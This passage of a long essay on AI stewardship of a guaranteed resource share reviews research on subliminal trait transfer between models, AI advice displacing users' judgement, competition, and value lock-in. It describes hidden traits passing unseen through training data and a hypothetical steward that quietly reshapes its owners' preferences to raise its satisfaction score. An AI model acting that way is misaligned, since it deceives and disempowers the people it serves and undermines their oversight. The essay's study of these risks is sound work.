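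d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the student starts with different parameters from the teacher, it has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student model learns a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so a shift that helps predict one model's numbers may not help predict another's.

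Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original numbers unchanged and training a small set of extra ones. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 12.9% without them.

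*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after retraining a whole model, and found that it could also pass between different models, although much more weakly. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every comparison model, and the typical rise in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median rise among them |
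|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base therefore makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't necessary. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, and a preference for a particular animal is very different from a theory of justice.

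Traits can also survive several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, had each student generate number lists to train the next fresh copy of the base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after the first round and 21.1% after the tenth, so each later round removed about a tenth of what was left. The untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Without their usual standing instructions, the last students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still detected the trait. The researchers chose two of the three chains of models because the teachers in those chains produced plenty of usable data, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

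The woman with the bird habitat might be delighted with a steward that loved owls, but less happy with one that had picked up a slight preference for the company that made its teacher. Reading the training data might not reveal that preference. Open models could increase the risk, because the owners and their data suppliers might all use the same popular model as a base. The owners could choose a base that their suppliers didn't use, or produce their own data. Both precautions would probably cost more, and the owners would still have to look for traits that appear only in some contexts.

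### Relying on AI for judgement

Owners who run their own steward on clean data might still ask outside systems what to do with the share. An adviser can gradually replace its user's judgement without trying to persuade her of anything, simply because she keeps asking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort three things. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

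- Her beliefs are distorted if the assistant leads her to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- Her value judgements are distorted if it pressures her into putting economic needs ahead of the forest when that isn't what she really thinks.
- Her actions are distorted if it writes her comment to the planners and the comment doesn't express her view.

The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, was a risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The rates were substantially higher when people discussed subjects such as relationships. At a rate of one in 1,000, someone who had three conversations a day would have about one seriously risky conversation a year. These ratings measure potential harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. But some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things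 such as "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. If companies train assistants on these ratings, the assistants may learn to take over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves. Competition between suppliers might not help, because users could leave an adviser that handed difficult questions back to them for one that didn't.

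People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

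The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients may have differed, and critics pointed out that the centres carried out far more examinations in the second period, which may have left the doctors rushed or tired. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last.

Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Most drivers can't navigate by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. People have always relied on experts without giving up their own values. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can decide whether a longer life is worth a painful operation, and she can get a second opinion.

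This arrangement works best when the expert chooses the means, the patient chooses the end, and the patient can eventually see how well it worked. It is less reassuring when the owners of a share ask an AI what they should want. If they take bad advice about what makes a friendship worth having, no scan will reveal the mistake. They would probably have to keep practising this kind of judgement, even if AI systems were better at it. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure against such practice, because people have less reason to develop skills they think AI will soon replace.

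### Can goodness compete?

The owners may feel too pressed to practise judgement or do anything else that slows them down. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether intense competition would wear away whatever makes values good. He separates the people or machines that do a job from the values that direct the work. If a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but her love for them is the reason for it. Similarly, AI systems could do nearly all future work and still serve human values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans won't be able to compete as workers in the long run, but this doesn't mean their values must lose too.

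Some competition harms everyone, as when countries build weapons they would all rather not pay for. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced technology will help the parties in such cases reach an agreement. He is more worried that good values may themselves be a handicap. His starkest example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted to make paperclips would refuse to do that, because it would need the galaxy's matter to make them. Other agents can't persuade the locust-like agent to slow down, because wasting the galaxy is part of what it wants.

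Less extreme agents could have smaller advantages of the same kind. They might be willing to lie or use strategies that cause suffering, or they might not bother to reflect on their goals, and they wouldn't have to protect fragile biological humans. People who had to keep pace with such agents might gradually start to do the same. Carlsmith adds that competition could favour people who come to value power for its own sake.

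A truly guaranteed share removes much of this pressure. Suppose outsiders grow by 3% a year, while the share's owners spend more on leisure and caring for one another and grow by 2%. Without a guarantee, a 1% share would shrink to about 0.38% of the total after a century and to less than 0.01% after 500 years. With a permanent claim to 1% of the total, including newly settled galaxies, the owners would keep their fraction however slowly they grew. If they were guaranteed only the resources they held at the start, they would fall behind just as they would with no guarantee.

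In a comment on the talk, one reader put the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts alone might lose only about a fifth of the future's value. The owners of a guaranteed share depend less on this estimate, because nobody can take their share. However, the guarantee doesn't entitle them to good terms from suppliers. If they had to run fast, ruthless businesses to pay for chips and energy, the competitive pressure would return. They might also feel they had to hand every decision to their stewards to trade with systems that think much faster than they do. A settlement that included the essentials would let them refuse those trades and live more simply.

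Owners could also compete with one another inside the share. Suppose half of it belongs to families who grow their wealth by 3% a year and half to families who grow theirs by 2%. After 500 years, the first group would own more than 99% of the share, even though outsiders had taken nothing. If those families had grown faster by giving up friendship, rest and care for the weak, most of the share would serve values that its original owners would have hated.

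The owners could prevent this by guaranteeing each community a fixed fraction of the share and giving someone the power to intervene if a community became cruel. But whoever held that power could also suppress changes the owners would welcome. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of control over competition, at least against locusts. He also finds such control frightening, because it could lead to tyranny or a world that stops learning.

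## Fixing the share's values early or leaving them open

The owners could try to protect the share through value lock-in, which means fixing a set of values so firmly that later people or systems cannot change it. They would decide now what the share is for and make that decision permanent. The woman with the farm might sign a permanent covenant that requires hedges, a pond and no buildings. The developer's agent would then have no reason to try to win her over, and her granddaughter couldn't replace the hedges with a lawn. But if the climate changed and the local birds came to need marsh, the manager would have to keep trimming hedges that no birds used.

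If she leaves the purpose open, she can switch to marsh, but somebody can also talk her into the resort. Neither choice makes the neighbour release water from his stream or keeps the manager honest. If nobody can amend the covenant, the manager's reading of it matters more, because the owner can no longer overrule him by changing the text.

### Reasons to leave values open

Flexible influence, in Christiano's sense, is valuable because its holder can learn more before deciding how to use it. An owner who fixes the purpose of her share on the first day keeps the resources but gives up that advantage.

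MacAskill thinks people should act as if they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he points out that writers from Plato's *Republic* onwards have described ideal societies that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to find any utopia designed today abhorrent.

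Nate Soares makes a similar point in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asking readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. If the Romans had reserved a province for their own values, a faithful steward would still be maintaining slavery there today. More careful drafting would not have helped much, since many of the most thoughtful Romans accepted slavery. The example is good evidence that fixing values early preserves mistakes, but weaker evidence that another 2,000 years of open change would improve values as much as the last 2,000 did.

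A mistake made now could also last far longer than a Roman one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. Rulers have always died and their institutions have drifted, but AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill adds that a country could lock in its own constitution at home without ruling the world, as long as it kept a stable share of global power. The owners of a guaranteed share would be in much the same position.

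Values could also become fixed without anybody deciding to fix the share's purpose. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, people who could design their children's values might end moral progress by passing on whatever norms were current. People might also become able to edit their own beliefs. Someone could make herself obey a religious teacher and always want to obey him, and no later argument would change her mind. Social pressure could make such edits common.

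Temporary control can become permanent too. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40. After ten such steps, they would have ruled for more than 10,000 years. A committee that the owners appointed to keep the share's values open could entrench itself in the same way. The owners would therefore have to actively maintain that openness, because leaving the values undecided wouldn't guarantee it.

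### Reasons to fix them early

If values are fragile, the worst kind of drift removes an essential component, and there may be nobody left who wants it back. For example, people who no longer care whether their experiences are real will not try to restore that concern. Suppose the value of the share depends on ten essential components, and each has a one in a thousand chance per generation of disappearing permanently. Over 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, the chance that all ten survive is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 14%. Fixing the share's purpose at the start would have preserved any component that purpose included.

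The same reasoning counts against fixing the values early, because a component that the founders forget is just as lost, and the steward will then defend the omission. Fixing a rule that preserves communities and their ways of life risks fewer omissions than fixing a list of goals, because people alive today still hold all their values, including those they would forget to write down.

MacAskill also explains why refusing to lock in values might seem "morally reckless". A supporter of democracy would not want to risk a fascist takeover in some later century, but a fascist could use the same argument against risking the return of democracy. Because the argument applies equally to everyone, however mistaken their values are, it is better as an explanation of why people will probably attempt lock-in than as a justification for it.

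Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) makes a more practical argument, pointing out that some deals benefit both sides only while the future is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can agree on terms before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Suppose two groups of owners each have an even chance of becoming the majority and controlling the whole share. If both groups value the first resources they get more than later ones, each gains by agreeing now that the winner will leave the loser a decent portion. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to sign. Owners who postpone every commitment until they are wiser will miss deals like this.

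Leaving values open can also require a worrying amount of power. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reads MacAskill as wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A power that can stop everyone else from locking in their values could probably lock in its own. Hanson also doubts that anything on Earth could be fixed forever, since he expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would be too late to help owners who regret a decision within its first century.

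*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, notes that people who leave the share's values open also have to stay alive to choose them. A steward with a fixed purpose could carry on even if a plague killed every owner.

### Stewards that can change what people want

An AI with a definite goal usually has a reason to protect that goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, can predict that it would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed to making staples. But a steward whose goal is to give people whatever they want has no comparable reason to protect their present wishes, because its goal stays the same when those wishes change.

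This also lets the steward succeed by changing what the owners want. Suppose it can satisfy 60% of their current preferences, but could satisfy 95% if it gradually led them to prefer things that are easy to supply. A steward that maximises satisfaction will do this unless something prevents it. It would not have to lie, because it could shift their preferences through the films it commissioned, the options it mentioned first and the way it taught children. The owners would sincerely report that their lives had improved.

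Even a steward with no such motive would influence people's values, whatever it did, if it ran the schools and answered most of their questions. Instructing it to do what people want wouldn't specify which influence it should have. An aligned steward might try to limit its effects on people, as Christiano expects, but it would need some standard for deciding which effects they would endorse.

One remedy is to make the steward serve the values people held on a fixed date, such as 2030. But people in 2030 will have had little reason to think about whether two people should be allowed to merge their minds, so their opinions on such questions will be naive. Another remedy is to ask what people would want if AI had never influenced them. Since AI would have affected nearly every part of their lives, the answer would depend on an imaginary history that the steward itself would probably have to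 construct.

Averaging people's values over a long period would mostly delay the effects of changes in those values. If values move steadily in one direction, an average of the past 100 years lags 50 years behind them.

The owners could also forbid methods that plainly damage people, such as terror, deceit and addiction. That would be worth doing, but ordinary upbringing is never neutral, and it changes values a great deal without damaging anyone.

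They could instead judge the steward's work each year by the wishes they had recorded at the start of that year. A steward that cared only about the current year's score would then gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. But a steward that planned decades ahead could still raise its later scores by making people's future wishes easier to satisfy.

Fixing the purpose removes this incentive, since the steward's goal no longer depends on the owners' opinions. But those opinions can still change, and after a few centuries the owners might be living in a world arranged for their ancestors. If the fixed purpose required the owners to be content with that world, the steward would have a reason to make them content.

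### How long to wait

A simple model makes the trade-off between learning and drift easier to see. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the owners wait T periods and then fix the share's purpose permanently. At the start, their description of their own values is half wrong. The error shrinks as they learn, so that after T periods it is 0.5exp(−0.1T). Meanwhile, drift costs them 1% of fidelity per period until they fix the purpose. Fidelity is then

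(1 − 0.5exp(−0.1T)) × exp(−0.01T)

The table compares this with a version in which drift costs 5% per period.

| Periods before fixing | Fidelity with 1% drift | Fidelity with 5% drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 17 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With 1% drift, the best time to fix is at about T = 17. With 5% drift it is at about T = 4. Waiting pays for as long as learning improves the description by a larger percentage each period than drift takes away. If d is the rate of drift, the two are equal at

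T = 10 × ln(0.5(0.1 + d)/d)

At d = 0.1 this gives zero, so owners who expect drift of 10% or more per period should fix the purpose immediately, even though half of it is wrong.

The share's owners are unlikely to know the drift rate, d. If they wait 17 periods because they expect 1% drift, and the true rate is 5%, they end up with a fidelity of 0.39, which is worse than if they had never waited. If the two rates are equally likely, the best compromise is to fix the values after eight or nine periods, for an expected fidelity of about 0.62. Reducing drift improves fidelity more than choosing the date well. Owners who cut drift from 5% to 1% and then fix the values at the right time gain 0.22 in fidelity.

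The model treats learning and drift as separate processes, although the same conversation with an outside system can both teach an owner something and mislead her. It also assumes that fidelity stops falling once the purpose is fixed, but whether that holds depends on the steward. Finally, the model leaves the length of a period unspecified. If AI speeds up both moral argument and cultural change tenfold, the best T is still the same number of periods but arrives in a tenth of the calendar time.

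Fragility raises a deeper doubt about the model, because the model reduces fidelity to a single number. At T = 17, the description is about 91% right and drift has left 84% of what the owners began with, and their product is 0.77. The 84% could mean that everything in the share is slightly worse than it should be. It could equally be the chance that no essential component has disappeared, in which case the owners face a 16% chance of getting nothing. People who would accept the first outcome might do a great deal to avoid the second.

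The date can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the early description lacks one essential component, and the owners don't notice until period 20. If value is the product of its components, fixing the purpose at period 17 yields nothing, whatever the formula gives. The curve is smooth only because people in the model correct their errors gradually. Real owners may notice a missing essential component all at once or not at all.

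### Fixing the procedure

The owners could fix the procedure for changing the share's purpose but leave open what people change it to. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not reached its best future but is well placed to find it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that an education will help. Similarly, a society might agree to keep many options available, encourage people to reflect and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted one such proposal, a "long reflection", which is a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what a good future would be.

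The steward of a guaranteed share would enforce a procedure for changing the share's purpose. The procedure might require repeated votes and a test of whether the change is endorsed. This would let the owners correct their founders' mistakes and would block sudden manipulation. Slow cultural drift could still get through, because a sound procedure carries out whatever people have come to want.

No procedure is neutral either. Suppose the founders give every person one vote and later decide that digital people count. The first community to copy its members a million times could then win every vote. If the founders exclude copies, they deny a vote to people who may deserve one. Christiano has argued that any better way of finding out what people want could become part of the process of reflection. That works only if people following the original process would recognise the improvement and be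 allowed to adopt it.

The owners could also give each rule an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. A limit based on computation would suit a society in which AI compresses a century of change into a few years. Thomas Jefferson believed that the earth belongs to the living, so he wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years.

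Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent terms took effect four years after that. MacAskill writes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks temporary arrangements suit questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, including what rights AI systems should have.

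Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can last, but outsiders would know when to campaign. If a protection for wilderness lapses by default, an outsider who wants the land only has to block its renewal. The owners could reduce this risk by keeping the old rule in force until they agreed on a replacement, although that would make the rule closer to permanent.

### Fixing a few protections

A narrower approach is to make a few rules permanent and leave everything else open. The owners might forbid torture, guarantee that anyone may leave a community, and ban the destruction of anything they could not recreate. In the omitted-attributes theorem, any attribute the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum. Permanent protections raise some of those minimums, which limits the damage that an unfaithful steward, a successful manipulator or a careless generation can do.

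They do not protect values that the founders leave off the list, and the list will probably favour things that are easy to check. According to the comment on Christiano's post, both AI systems and institutions are easier to build for such goals. For example, a court can establish whether a forest is still standing more easily than it can decide whether friendship has become shallow.

Permanent rules may also expand over time. MacAskill warns that even if a world commits itself only to minimal moral norms, those norms could lead inevitably to more thorough lock-in. For example, enforcing a ban on cruelty to digital minds would require inspectors with access to every computer, and whoever commands the inspectors could start to enforce other things.

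### Dividing the share among communities

The owners could also divide the share among communities with different rules, some fixed and some open. *what is value lock in youtube video*, a script posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests "ideological charter cities", autonomous communities that would test different ideas under their own laws without making the policies hard to reverse. The proposal is brief and written for a popular audience, but it suits the share well because the owners would not have to agree on one date for fixing their values or one text defining them.

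Dividing the share among communities protects best against the kind of loss that nobody regrets afterwards, because a value that one community drops may survive in another. Suppose each community that holds a value has a 10% chance per century of losing it. A community on its own has about a 35% chance of still holding the value after ten centuries. If communities that have lost the value have a 50% chance per century of relearning it from neighbours, about five sixths of communities will hold it in the long run, unless they all lose it at once. That might happen if the same few AI systems shape all of them.

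Small communities would also have less bargaining power when they buy things. If 100 communities divide a 1% share equally, each has 0.01% of the world's resources to spend on chips and energy. They could buy essentials together, but would then need common rules about whom to trade with. Children born in a cruel community might never learn that they could leave.

The first division is an early decision that may last. MacAskill points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the starting distribution could shape who holds them indefinitely, even if some owners later trade or give theirs away. Owners who set up the share before anyone has thought of a particular good way of life could leave no room for it. They might keep part of the share unallocated for communities that don't yet exist, although somebody would have to control that part in the meantime.

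### Preserving people and records

Preserving people would more directly address the fear that nobody will remember what the share has lost. MacAskill compares restarting the original version of a constitutional AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If the technology ever allowed it, the owners could also preserve ordinary people and wake a few each century to ask what they thought of the changes. A woken person who still cared about real discovery could object that her descendants only felt as if they were discovering things.

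This would make drift easier to notice but would protect the owners less well against manipulation, since preserved people, like reference minds, would depend on their briefings. Diaries, films and laws take fewer resources to keep and are much harder to influence through fear or flattery. But nobody can ask a diary a follow-up question, so a steward that wanted a convenient answer would have more freedom in interpreting what the diary says.

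The owners would also have to decide how much power to give preserved people. If preserved people could veto every change, the share would keep their mistakes along with their wisdom, much as if the founders had fixed its purpose themselves. If they could only give advice, a generation that no longer shared their values could ignore it. The owners could instead let them delay a change for 20 years and spend a small part of the share on keeping the old way of life going. The granddaughter could then have her lawn, as long as she left one field with its hedges for anyone who later wanted the birds back.
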